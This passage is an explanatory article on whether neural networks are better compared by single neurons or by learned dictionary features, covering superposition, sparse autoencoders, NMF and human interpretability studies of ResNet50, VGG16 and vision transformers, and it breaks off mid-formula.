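# Comparing neural networks by neurons or by dictionary features

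## Neurons, features and what it means to compare two networks

To compare the insides of two neural networks, researchers run both on the same inputs and relate the numbers that their layers produce. They may want to know which of two image classifiers a person could check more easily, whether two separately trained language models learned the same internal concepts, or what extra training changed in a model. They have to pick a unit of comparison before they can count or match anything. The two main candidates are the single neuron and the learned feature.

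### Activations and neurons

A neural network processes an input in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For one input, a layer with $p$ neurons produces $p$ activations, which form a vector $x$, or a point in a $p$-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. Describing the layer's activity by these coordinates is called using the neuron basis.

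Other axes would describe the same point equally well, but there is a reason to start with neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the network treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, call axes like these a privileged basis. In at least some networks, these axes are also easier to interpret. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes a test that randomly rotated the axes of a 256-unit layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and measured how well the new axes matched concepts that people can name. Interpretability fell significantly, even though the rotation lost no information. However, according to the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that individual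 neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

A neuron's number has no meaning outside its own network. Swapping neurons 17 and 42 of one layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output the same, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of $p$ neurons has $p!$ such orderings, and the one that a training run ends up with depends on its random starting point, set by the seed. Neuron 17 in one network therefore need not correspond to neuron 17 in a network trained from another seed. To compare neurons across the two networks, researchers must first pair them up, usually by how strongly their activations correlate over a shared set of inputs. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) defines a similarity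 score as the average correlation under the best possible pairing.

Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) starts from the original model's weights. Neuron 17 of the fine-tuned copy began as neuron 17 of the original, so neurons in the two models can be paired by position. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses this pairing to compare each neuron of a fine-tuned language model with its counterpart in the base model, to find those responsible for a behaviour that the fine-tuning introduced.

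### Features, polysemanticity and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a dog's snout in a picture or the fact that a passage is in Korean. The term has no agreed definition. Bereska and Gavves take features to be the units of a representation that nobody can break down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a human would recognise them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use a more operational version in which every feature is a direction in activation space, and a layer's activity is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

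$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present in the input, and $b$ is a constant offset. Most work comparing networks by features assumes something like this equation.

If every $d_i$ ran along a single neuron's axis, reading neurons would amount to reading features. A neuron that lines up with one feature in this way is called monosemantic. Many neurons instead look polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The standard example is a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron fires on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations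 for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, the explanation captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%.

The leading explanation of polysemanticity is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Features then have to share neurons, and they interfere with one another. Polysemanticity is an observed property of neurons and superposition is one hypothesis about its cause, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A two-neuron example shows how one can occur without the other.

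Two networks, A and B, could each represent the features cat and car with two neurons whose activations can be negative or positive. In network A, cat lies along $(1, 0)$ and car along $(0, 1)$, so each neuron represents one feature. In network B, cat lies along $(0.8, 0.6)$ and car along $(-0.6, 0.8)$. These directions are still perpendicular, but they don't run along the neuron axes. A picture of a cat sets B's neurons to 0.8 and 0.6, and a picture of a car sets them to −0.6 and 0.8. B's second neuron therefore fires for both cats and cars, like the one in Inception v1, even though B has as many neurons as features and there is no crowding. Adding 0.8 times the first neuron's activation to 0.6 times the second's recovers the strength of cat, with no contribution from car.

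If we add dog as a third feature, the directions have to overlap, because a plane has room for only two mutually perpendicular directions. They can, for instance, be spaced 120 degrees apart, so that each has a dot product of −0.5 with the other two. A picture of a cat alone then gives a reading of 1 along the cat direction and −0.5 along the others, and a function like ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero, so all three readings are correct. A picture with both a cat and a car gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. This overlap between features is called superposition, and it works tolerably as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Larger layers have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

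If a network's features were merely rotated relative to its neurons, a rotation would be enough to recover them. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet even principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activity varies most, gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. But no set of perpendicular axes can separate three features in a two-dimensional space.

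Neurons can also become polysemantic without rotation or crowding. Bricken and colleagues consider a single binary neuron in a model that must predict the next token from one of four equally likely features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token correctly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. This helped persuade them that designing networks without superposition would not produce monosemantic neurons, and that it was better to train the network as usual and decompose its activity afterwards.

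### Learning a dictionary

Dictionary learning takes a large record of a layer's activity and looks for a set of directions such that a few of them at a time suffice to rebuild each activation vector. The set of directions is the dictionary. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with an encoder and a decoder. In the form that Bricken and colleagues use, these are

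$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

The encoder turns the $p$ neuron activations into $m$ numbers, usually with $m$ larger than $p$. Each of the $m$ units is a latent, the dictionary's candidate for a feature. The columns of the decoder matrix $W_d$ are the directions, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

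$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

averaged over the recorded inputs. The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction. The L1 term adds up the latent activations and penalises the total, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes.

A TopK SAE enforces sparsity more directly. It keeps the $K$ largest outputs of the encoder, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error. Under an L1 penalty, the number of active latents varies from input to input, and the penalty also shrinks latents that should be active. TopK fixes the number and avoids the shrinkage, but it allows an image of a blank wall as many latents as one of a busy street. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, set $K = 38$ and give most of their vision models a dictionary of 7,680 latents, ten for every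 dimension of the layer. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

Recovering 7,680 numbers from 768 is impossible in general, but if only a few of the 7,680 differ from zero and the directions are spread out well enough, there can be just one sparse combination that fits. The loss uses sparsity as a stand-in for "one thing at a time" and includes no measure of meaning. The researcher picks both the level of sparsity and the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single easily measured quantity they could use to judge whether an SAE had found good features, as test loss is used for ordinary models, and did not find one that satisfied them.

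The other method that matters here is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Stack the activations for $n$ inputs into a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and find

$$(Z^\star, D^\star) = \underset{Z \ge 0,\; D \ge 0}{\arg\min}\; \lVert A - Z D^\top \rVert_F$$

where the $m$ columns of $D$ are the dictionary, the rows of $Z$ give the strength of each element for each input, and the norm is the square root of the summed squared errors. All entries must be zero or positive. Parts can therefore only add up, never cancel, and in practice this tends to make the codes sparse without any explicit penalty. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, chose NMF over SAEs for two reasons. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, while an SAE can learn directions with negative entries that no actual activity could follow. They also regard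 NMF as more stable, since SAE training is sensitive to its settings.

### In what sense a dictionary is model-agnostic

Dictionaries are attractive for comparison because they might describe two networks in terms that don't depend on how either one arranges its neurons. For SAEs, this holds exactly under pure rotations. If we rotate all of a layer's activations and rotate the encoder and decoder to match, every latent fires just as before, with the same loss. A good SAE for network A in the cat-and-car example therefore corresponds to an equally good one for network B, with identical latent activations. NMF has no such guarantee. It replaces neurons as the units but still depends on the neuron axes, because it requires that there be no negative entries in neuron coordinates, and a rotation can break that condition. NMF already can't handle network B, which has an entry of −0.6.

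Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the case for a common language rests on assumptions. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) makes three. The first is that features are linear, meaning that they correspond to directions. The second is that features are sparse, and the layer is a compressed projection of a larger space in which each feature has its own dimension. The third is that independently trained models recover the same larger space. This last assumption is awkward because researchers often want to find out whether two networks share their features, and a method that assumes they do can't also provide unsupervised evidence for it.

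SAE latents, like neurons, have no shared numbering across networks. Latent 17 of one network's SAE need not match latent 17 of another's, so the researcher has to match latents by correlation or fit one dictionary to both networks jointly.

### Three questions that get run together

"Comparing representations" can mean at least three things, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

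*Which network's units are easier for people to understand?* Researchers score each network separately, without matching its units to units in the other. In their 2024 study, Colin and colleagues showed people images that strongly activate a unit and asked them to pick out another image that does the same. In their 2026 study, they asked people to click where a feature would fire in a new image, or to describe the feature in words.

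Asking whether two networks represent the same features requires some link between them, and Dhimoila and colleagues point out that this link can take two forms. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the activity of the two networks on the same input, translation means that A's encoder followed by B's decoder reproduces B's activity, so $W_d^B f_A(x_A) + b_d^B \approx x_B$. Concept consistency means that the same latents fire to the same degree in both networks, so $f_A(x_A) \approx f_B(x_B)$. Under idealised conditions the two properties provably occur together, but in experiments, training for one did not reliably produce the other.

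*Which features does only one network have?* This is the main question for someone auditing a new version of a model, and the hardest of the three to answer because it requires showing that a feature is absent. If a latent has no match in the other dictionary, the other network may lack the feature, or its dictionary may have missed the feature or split it among several latents.

Two networks can be equally easy to understand but share no features. They can also share every feature while one network's neurons are far more readable than the other's, as in the cat-and-car example.

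A comparison can go wrong in two ways, whichever question it addresses. A hidden difference is a real difference that the comparison misses. Suppose one network's features are very clear to people but spread over many neurons, while another's are murkier but sit on single neurons. A test that shows people only neurons could easily rate the two networks equal. A false difference is one that the comparison reports only because of its method or because of packing (which features share which neurons, and with what weights). If cats and cars occur independently and vary equally, the neurons of networks A and B correlate at only 0.8 under the best pairing, even though the networks represent the same things. One useful check is to compare training runs that differ only in seed, which shows how large a gap the method can report without any deliberate change to the model. This baseline is imperfect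 because two seeds may really learn somewhat different features.

### The argument in four premises

Colin and colleagues compress the argument against neuron-level comparison into half a sentence in their 2026 study: neurons can mask differences between models because "the impact of superposition is itself model-specific". Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Single neurons mix features.
2. Networks differ in how they mix them.
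3. So a score computed neuron by neuron blends what a network represents with how the network packs it.
4. A dictionary undoes the mixing well enough to compare networks by their features.

If all four hold, then researchers should compare dictionary features.

Until autumn 2026, most researchers accepted that neurons mix features. That October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples, and estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons of a related model have either a single role or one that dominates causally. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what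 neurons add to a model's output rather than at what makes them fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some of this disagreement is about how to count concepts. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, for sea voyages in general and steam engines, which could count as one concept or three. But some of the disagreement is substantive, because Cammarata also denies that networks pack unrelated things together arbitrarily. If that's right, two networks have less freedom to pack the same features differently, which weakens premise 2 as well as premise 1.

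Premise 2 matters because if all networks mixed features equally, neuron-level scores would all be too low but might still rank the networks correctly. The premise covers differences both in how much networks mix features and in which features they combine. Longon and colleagues found that toy networks differing only in their seed combined different features. The individual neurons of two such networks might be equally readable in a human test and still match badly when paired across the networks.

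Premise 3 follows from the first two for scores that depend on individual neurons. Many popular similarity scores don't, because rotating the activations leaves them unchanged. But in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) derive that under superposition, packing affects the common linear scores too. They conclude only that these scores compare activity rather than features, not that the scores are defective. This seems right, since someone who plans to audit a network neuron by neuron should want the score to reflect packing.

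The argument relies most on premise 4, specifically on "well enough", whose meaning depends on the question. Dictionaries that miss a good share of the features could still support a ranking of networks by average readability, provided they miss about the same kinds in each network, but they could not support a claim that only one network has some feature. Two dictionaries fitted to the same network can also disagree, so a difference between the dictionaries of two networks doesn't by itself show that the networks differ.

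## ResNet50 and VGG16: a difference that appears only with a dictionary

ResNet50 and VGG16 are convolutional networks from the mid-2010s. They scan an image with small learned filters, and both learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. VGG16 is a plain stack of layers, while ResNet50 is deeper and has skip connections that carry activity past some of its layers. People find single neurons about equally easy to interpret in the two networks, but they find directions from a learned dictionary somewhat easier to interpret in ResNet50. Comparing only neurons may therefore hide a difference between the networks.

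### Nine networks, one neuron at a time

The test behind this result was originally a way to compare neurons. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked whether vision models had become easier to understand as they grew. One of their reasons to expect this was superposition. A larger network has more neurons for its features, so the features should need to share neurons less.

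They chose nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The nine included ResNet50 but not VGG16. They drew 84 units at random from each network. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a whole channel, meaning one filter's responses averaged over all positions in the image. The studies below call this a neuron.

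One side of the screen shows nine photographs that strongly activate the neuron, and the other side shows nine that activate it least. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant picks the one that belongs with the strongly activating set. About 30 people judged each neuron, and its interpretability score is the share of correct answers. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

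All nine networks scored around 80%. A few pairs differed significantly, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. But Zimmermann and colleagues found no "practically relevant" difference between any of the networks. They had set that threshold at 10 percentage points when planning the study, and the gaps discussed below are much smaller.

Even with a score of 80%, people could recognise what excites a neuron most without being able to predict much of its other behaviour. Scores dropped sharply when the two middle photographs came from slightly less extreme parts of the neuron's range, such as the 99th percentile. The comparison also assumed, as Zimmermann and colleagues say, that networks encode features along the axes of individual neurons. If some networks do this less than others, equal neuron scores can hide a difference.

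### An automatic score and a tail of unreadable neurons

Human judgements are expensive, so the 2023 study covered only 767 neurons. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating reference images, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two photographs in the middle, and $s(q, E)$ the average similarity of a photograph to a reference set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

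$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big), \qquad \Delta_\pm = s(q^\pm, E^+) - s(q^\pm, E^-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant that they fitted to a small share of the human data. If the right photograph resembles the strongly activating set more than the wrong one does, $p$ exceeds one half. A neuron's score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

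The score correlates at 0.80 with human scores for single neurons, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows, and at 0.98 for network averages. It also predicted how hard untested neurons would be. Zimmermann and colleagues used it to pick the 42 easiest and the 42 hardest untested neurons in GoogLeNet and in ResNet50, then gave them to 236 new participants. The participants found the neurons picked as easy much easier than randomly chosen ones, and those picked as hard much harder.

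They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and most of that variation came from the lowest-scoring units in each network. The best neurons score about 0.95 in almost every network. In the networks with the widest spread, the scores form two peaks, one of them just above chance. So a network can have a low average because more of its neurons are nearly unreadable, even if the rest are as clear as those in other networks.

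One would expect to find polysemantic neurons in this tail, since the images that activate them most strongly have little in common. But a low score can't confirm that a neuron is polysemantic, because a neuron that responds consistently to something neither people nor DreamSim detect would also score low. Zimmermann and colleagues found that, within networks, wider layers tend to have more readable neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, but they caution that width is correlated with other properties, such as a layer's depth.

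### The same task with dictionary elements

*Local vs Distributed Representations* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) adapted the human task to compare neurons with dictionary directions in ResNet50 only. The March 2026 version, retitled *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, added VGG16. It quotes automatic neuron scores of 89.27% for VGG16 and 87.40% for ResNet50. These scores would be a slight reason to prefer VGG16 when choosing between the two on neuron readability.

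The 2026 version reports three experiments with 481 participants and analyzes the 392 who passed the attention checks. Colin and colleagues tested 80 neurons per network, and for ResNet50 they started from units that Zimmermann and colleagues had already used. The screen looked the same as before, with nine reference images on each side and two images in the middle. Each participant saw only neurons or only dictionary elements and completed 40 trials, each about a different unit.

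They built a separate small dictionary for every neuron:

1. Find the 300 images that activate the neuron most.
2. Record the activity of the whole layer on those images and factorise it with NMF into ten directions.
3. Keep the one direction that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 images.
4. Take a pool of 2,900 images, made up of the neuron's 2,500 strongest and 400 weakest, and rank them by activation along the chosen direction.
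5. Draw the reference and test images from the two ends of this ranking, as for the neuron itself.

The ten directions only have to describe how the layer responds to images that excite one particular neuron. If that neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, for example, the factorisation has a fair chance of giving each its own direction. Ten directions would be far too few to describe everything a layer with hundreds of channels represents.

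The choice of direction in step 3 could have biased the comparison. A random choice might have picked a direction that holds only leftover noise, which would have been unfair to the dictionary. Choosing the direction that matters most for the network's output would have been unfair to the neurons, which weren't chosen that way. Choosing by frequency is a reasonable compromise, although it still selects the dictionary direction from ten candidates, when there were no alternative neurons to choose from.

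### Guessing from the category

People can sometimes solve this task without knowing what a unit responds to. If the weakly activating panel is full of monkeys and one of the two photographs in the middle shows a monkey, they can simply choose the other. The second experiment tried to block this shortcut by matching the categories in the two panels. For each set of strongly activating images, Colin and colleagues looked for weakly activating ones with the same ImageNet labels. When they found too few, they broadened the labels step by step using WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that places a dog breed, for example, under "dog".

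In the 2024 version, neurons in ResNet50 scored 78.8% without this control and 76.2% with it. Dictionary elements rose from 83.5% to 85.1%, so the dictionary's lead grew from 4.7 to 8.9 points. This pattern would make sense if category guessing had inflated the neuron scores, especially in the deepest layers, where the neuron score fell most. However, the increase in the lead was not statistically significant ($p = .13$). Colin and colleagues describe the control as only partly successful, because for many units they could match only broad categories.

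### Four scores

| | Neurons | Dictionary elements | Gain from dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | +8.9 |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | +4.4 |
| ResNet50 minus VGG16 | −0.9 | +3.6 | +4.5 |

Dictionary elements did better than neurons in both networks. The two networks did not differ significantly when compared by neurons ($p = .71$), but they did when compared by dictionary elements ($p = .016$). Colin and colleagues conclude that the neuron comparison had masked ResNet50's advantage.

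The dictionary's lead was larger in deeper layers. In the 2024 analysis of ResNet50 with the category control, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.07 with each step of depth for dictionary elements. For neurons the slope was 0.09 lower, so their scores were flat or fell slightly. The neuron result seems to conflict with the automatic neuron score, which rises with depth through most of the typical network. Category guessing may again be the explanation. Deep neurons tend to respond to particular kinds of object, which makes their two panels easy to tell apart by category, and the automatic score doesn't control for that.

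The depth effect also complicates the comparison between networks. If the dictionary helps more in deep layers, a network's overall gain depends on how many of its 80 units come from those layers. ResNet50 and VGG16 differ greatly in depth, so there is no obviously correct way to match the two samples.

Colin and colleagues also checked that the network uses the directions people find clear. In the 2024 version, they set a unit's activation to zero and measured how far the network's score for its answer fell, averaged over the 300 images that activate the unit most. The fall was larger for dictionary elements than for neurons everywhere except in the first block of layers. This shows that the patterns people recognised play a part in the network's decisions. It is weaker evidence that dictionary elements matter *more* than neurons, because zeroing a direction that spans many neurons removes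 more of the layer's activity. In the 2026 version, they claim only that dictionary elements are at least as relevant to decisions as neurons.

### How closely the directions follow neurons

Colin and colleagues suggest that a dictionary helps ResNet50 more than VGG16 because ResNet50's features lie further from its neuron axes. To support this explanation, they measure axis-alignment, which is how closely dictionary directions coincide with single neurons.

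One simple way to express this uses the angle between a direction and the nearest neuron axis. For a direction $d$ with one entry $d_j$ per neuron, the cosine of that angle is

$$a(d) = \frac{\max_j |d_j|}{\lVert d \rVert_2}$$

A direction's axis-alignment equals 1 if it runs along a single neuron and falls to $1/\sqrt{p}$ if it spreads evenly over all $p$ neurons. Averaging over a dictionary gives one number for a layer or a network. On Colin and colleagues' index, axis-alignment is 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

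The order fits their explanation that when directions lie further from the axes, reading single neurons should lose more and the dictionary should recover more. But 0.05 is a small difference, and these are only two networks. They also differ in depth, skip connections and width, any of which could affect both the alignment and the scores. ResNet50's widest layers have 2,048 channels and VGG16's convolutional layers have at most 512, so a direction in ResNet50 has more neurons to spread over. Unless an alignment index corrects for this, it will tend to be lower in wider layers.

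Low alignment is also poor evidence of superposition, as the cat-and-car example shows. Network B has no crowding, yet $a(d)$ is 0.8 for both of its directions. In the crowded version with dog added, if one of the three directions lies along a neuron axis, the values are 1, 0.87 and 0.87. Their average is 0.91, so the network with superposition is more aligned with its neurons than the one without.

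The gain from a dictionary doesn't settle whether features are superposed either. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* improved on AlexNet's neurons with principal components, which only rotate the axes and don't separate superposed features.

In the 2026 abstract, Colin and colleagues call ResNet50's lower alignment "consistent with more distributed and potentially more superposed representations". Their later study of vision transformers makes this interpretation without the hedge. The ResNet50 result supports a weaker claim, that neuron axes may be a worse guide to one network than to another, for whatever reason, but that would be enough for someone choosing a unit of comparison.

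### Does the choice of basis change the comparison?

A significant gap for dictionary elements and a non-significant one for neurons don't by themselves show that the two gaps differ. Two nearly identical gaps can easily fall on either side of the significance threshold. The claim that neurons mask a difference is a claim about the difference between the gaps, which statisticians call an interaction. Here it is

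$$(85.1 - 81.5) - (76.2 - 77.1) = 3.6 - (-0.9) = 4.5 \text{ points}$$

The 95% intervals published by Colin and colleagues allow a rough test of this number, although they don't report this calculation themselves. The intervals extend about 1.4 to 1.6 points on either side of each score, which implies standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8. If the four scores are independent, the standard error of the interaction is the square root of the sum of the four squared standard errors, or about 1.6 points. The interaction is then about 2.9 standard errors from zero ($z \approx 2.9$), and a difference at least this large would occur by chance less than once in 200 times. Using log-odds instead of percentages gives a slightly larger $z$, so the result doesn't depend on which of these scales is used.

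The intervals around these scores are too narrow, so the difference is weaker evidence that the basis matters than it appears. The intervals are about as wide as they would be if the roughly 2,600 answers behind each score were independent. They are not, because they concern only 80 units, some of which are much harder than others. In the pilot for their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found standard deviations of about 15 points between units. With that much variation, choosing 80 units at random gives their average a standard error of 1.7 points, about twice what the intervals imply, even before any other source of error.

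The experiments on category guessing show how much this can matter. The dictionary's lead over neurons grew by 4.2 points when Colin and colleagues added the control. That interaction is almost the same size as the one here, and it looks just as convincing when calculated from the published intervals, with $z \approx 2.8$. But their regression, which allows for differences between participants and between units, gave a $z$ of only 1.5, which is not significant.

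The $p$-values for the two gaps between networks suggest something in between. They look like one-sided values, from tests of whether ResNet50 is better rather than whether the networks differ. If so, the two-sided value for the dictionary gap is .032 instead of .016, which is still below .05. These values imply a standard error of about 1.7 points for each gap and about 2.3 for the interaction. The interaction then has $z \approx 1.9$, close to the threshold for significance. This $z$ could be somewhat too low, because every dictionary element comes from one of the tested neurons. If hard neurons tend to yield hard elements, some of the variation between units cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other.

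The data only slightly favour the claim that the basis changes the comparison. A single regression that included both networks and both bases, and accounted for the sampling of units, would give a firmer answer without new participants. Testing more units would help more than recruiting more people to judge the same ones.

The VGG16 scores also came later, since the 2024 version has the same ResNet50 scores but no VGG16. Scores on this task vary between studies. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants scored about 83% on ResNet50 neurons, while Colin and colleagues' scored 78.8% on a similar set in their first experiment. That difference, on the same network, is larger than the 3.6-point gap between ResNet50 and VGG16. A shift that affects neuron and dictionary scores equally would cancel out in the interaction, which is another reason to look at the interaction rather than the dictionary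 gap alone.

Even if the gap is real, it is well under the 10 points that Zimmermann and colleagues required for practical relevance. By their standard, the two networks are equally readable in either basis. That standard may be too strict when scores are already above 80%, because a 3.6-point gap then means people make about a fifth fewer errors with ResNet50. Still, the gap doesn't justify choosing ResNet50 over VGG16 for a safety-critical use.

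### What kind of dictionary this was

The dictionaries in this study are quite unlike the SAEs that most researchers now use, each of which describes a whole layer. Colin and colleagues fitted 80 small factorisations per network, each to 300 images chosen for how strongly they activated a single neuron. A feature that none of the tested neurons responds to strongly could not appear. The study therefore compares what people see in features extracted from individual neurons' images, which is narrower than comparing the features of two networks.

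The cleaned-up version might also be clearer simply because it uses a narrower set of images. If you split 300 images into ten groups and keep the largest, its images will look more alike than the original 300 almost regardless of what the network represents. This can't be the only reason, since the directions come from the network's own activity and removing them affects its decisions. But the study has no control that groups the same images by appearance alone, so it is hard to say how much of the 8.9-point gain comes from finding features and how much from narrowing the set. This objection applies less to the gap between networks, since both went through the same procedure, unless the images that excite ResNet50's neurons are simply easier to sort.

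Colin and colleagues call their measure visual coherence and acknowledge that it is a loose proxy for interpretability, because someone can group images correctly without being able to explain what the images share. The score that people could reach without understanding a feature may also differ between models. Even an untrained ResNet50 scores above chance on the automatic version of the task, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. This possible difference between models is one reason to want a task like the one in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), where people predict where in a new image a feature will activate.

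A small experiment with SAEs provides some evidence on whether the pattern depends on matrix factorisation. Zimmermann and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of GoogLeNet and one of ResNet50 and scored the latents automatically. In the GoogLeNet layer, the neurons already averaged 91.2%, and the SAEs scored about the same, from 90% to 92%. In the ResNet50 layer, the neurons averaged only 85.4%, while SAEs with ten times as many latents as the layer had units averaged between 89.2% and 92.2%, depending on sparsity.

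The two layers' scores differ by almost six points in the neuron basis but are level with the best SAEs. If the question is how readable the layers' features are, the difference in neuron scores is misleading. Colin and colleagues describe the opposite error for ResNet50 and VGG16, where comparing neurons misses a difference that appears with a dictionary. Two layers and an automatic score are weak evidence, and the ResNet50 figure is the best of eight settings. But ResNet50 also gains more from the dictionary in Colin and colleagues' comparison, which used matrix factorisation and human judges instead of SAEs and an automatic score.

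## Six vision transformers compared on sparse autoencoder features

In the two-panel task, people can often pick the right photograph by elimination, and how often this works differs between networks. A better choice of unit can't fix this problem. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin and colleagues, May 2026) first measures the effect, then uses different tasks to compare six newer models by their SAE latents.

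### Scores with uninformative images

They reused two of the networks from the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and computes a vector for each. They kept the panel of weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each neuron's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Such images give almost no information about what activates the neuron, so participants should have scored 50%.

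They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (95% interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (51.3 to 55.9). They could still rule out a photograph that resembled the weakly activating panel.

In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Subtracting the baselines gives

$$83 - 60.0 = 23.0, \qquad 80 - 53.6 = 26.4$$

and the ranking reverses. (Colin and colleagues print 27 for the second figure, apparently because their first version rounded the baseline to 53%.)

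However, subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction. Suppose that people recognise the pattern in a share $k$ of trials and otherwise fall back on elimination, which succeeds at the baseline rate $g$. Their score is then $p = k + (1-k)g$, so

$$k = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is practically a tie. Even the 3.4-point lead from subtraction is within sampling error, since its standard error is about 2 points. So ResNet-50's published lead can't be trusted, but the control doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret either.

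The published lead may well be an artifact of the task. Using dictionary elements instead would not remove it, because people can use elimination on those too. The two baselines differ by 6.4 points, more than the 3.6-point gap between ResNet50 and VGG16 that Colin and colleagues measured on dictionary elements with the same kind of task.

### Choosing comparable latents

The new study covers six vision transformers. ViT-S/16 and the larger ViT-B/16 are supervised models, trained on labelled images. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B/16, are foundation models, trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text.

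For each model, Colin and colleagues selected latents as follows:

1. Train a TopK SAE on the model's final representation of every patch in about 1.28 million ImageNet images. With $K = 38$, about 0.5% of the latents are active on a patch (1% for the smaller ViT-S).
2. Train a linear classifier on the frozen model to predict ImageNet categories. Estimate each latent's contribution to a prediction by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the prediction with respect to it.
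3. Take one image from each of 559 broad categories that cover the 1,000 ImageNet labels, using the same 559 images for all six models.
4. For each image, keep the three latents that contribute most to the prediction, leaving out any that are active on more than 10% of patches.

This produces 1,677 image-latent pairs per model. Because the images are shared, the latents have comparable roles in the different models, which random sampling would not ensure. The design also uses more latents rather than more trials per latent, because a pilot had shown that this stabilises a model's average faster.

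The same latent can be important for several images, so the number of distinct latents ranges from 545 for CLIP (7% of its dictionary) to 1,305 for ViT-B (17%). The results therefore cover only features that matter for ImageNet classification, and a model's other features could be more or less clear.

### Pointing and describing

In the pointing task, participants see an artificial image that strongly activates the latent, nine photographs that do the same, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the latent's activation changes. Participants then see a new photograph and click where they expect the feature to be.

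The resulting score, localizability, compares the click with the new photograph's heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than at the click, and $p_\mu$ the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

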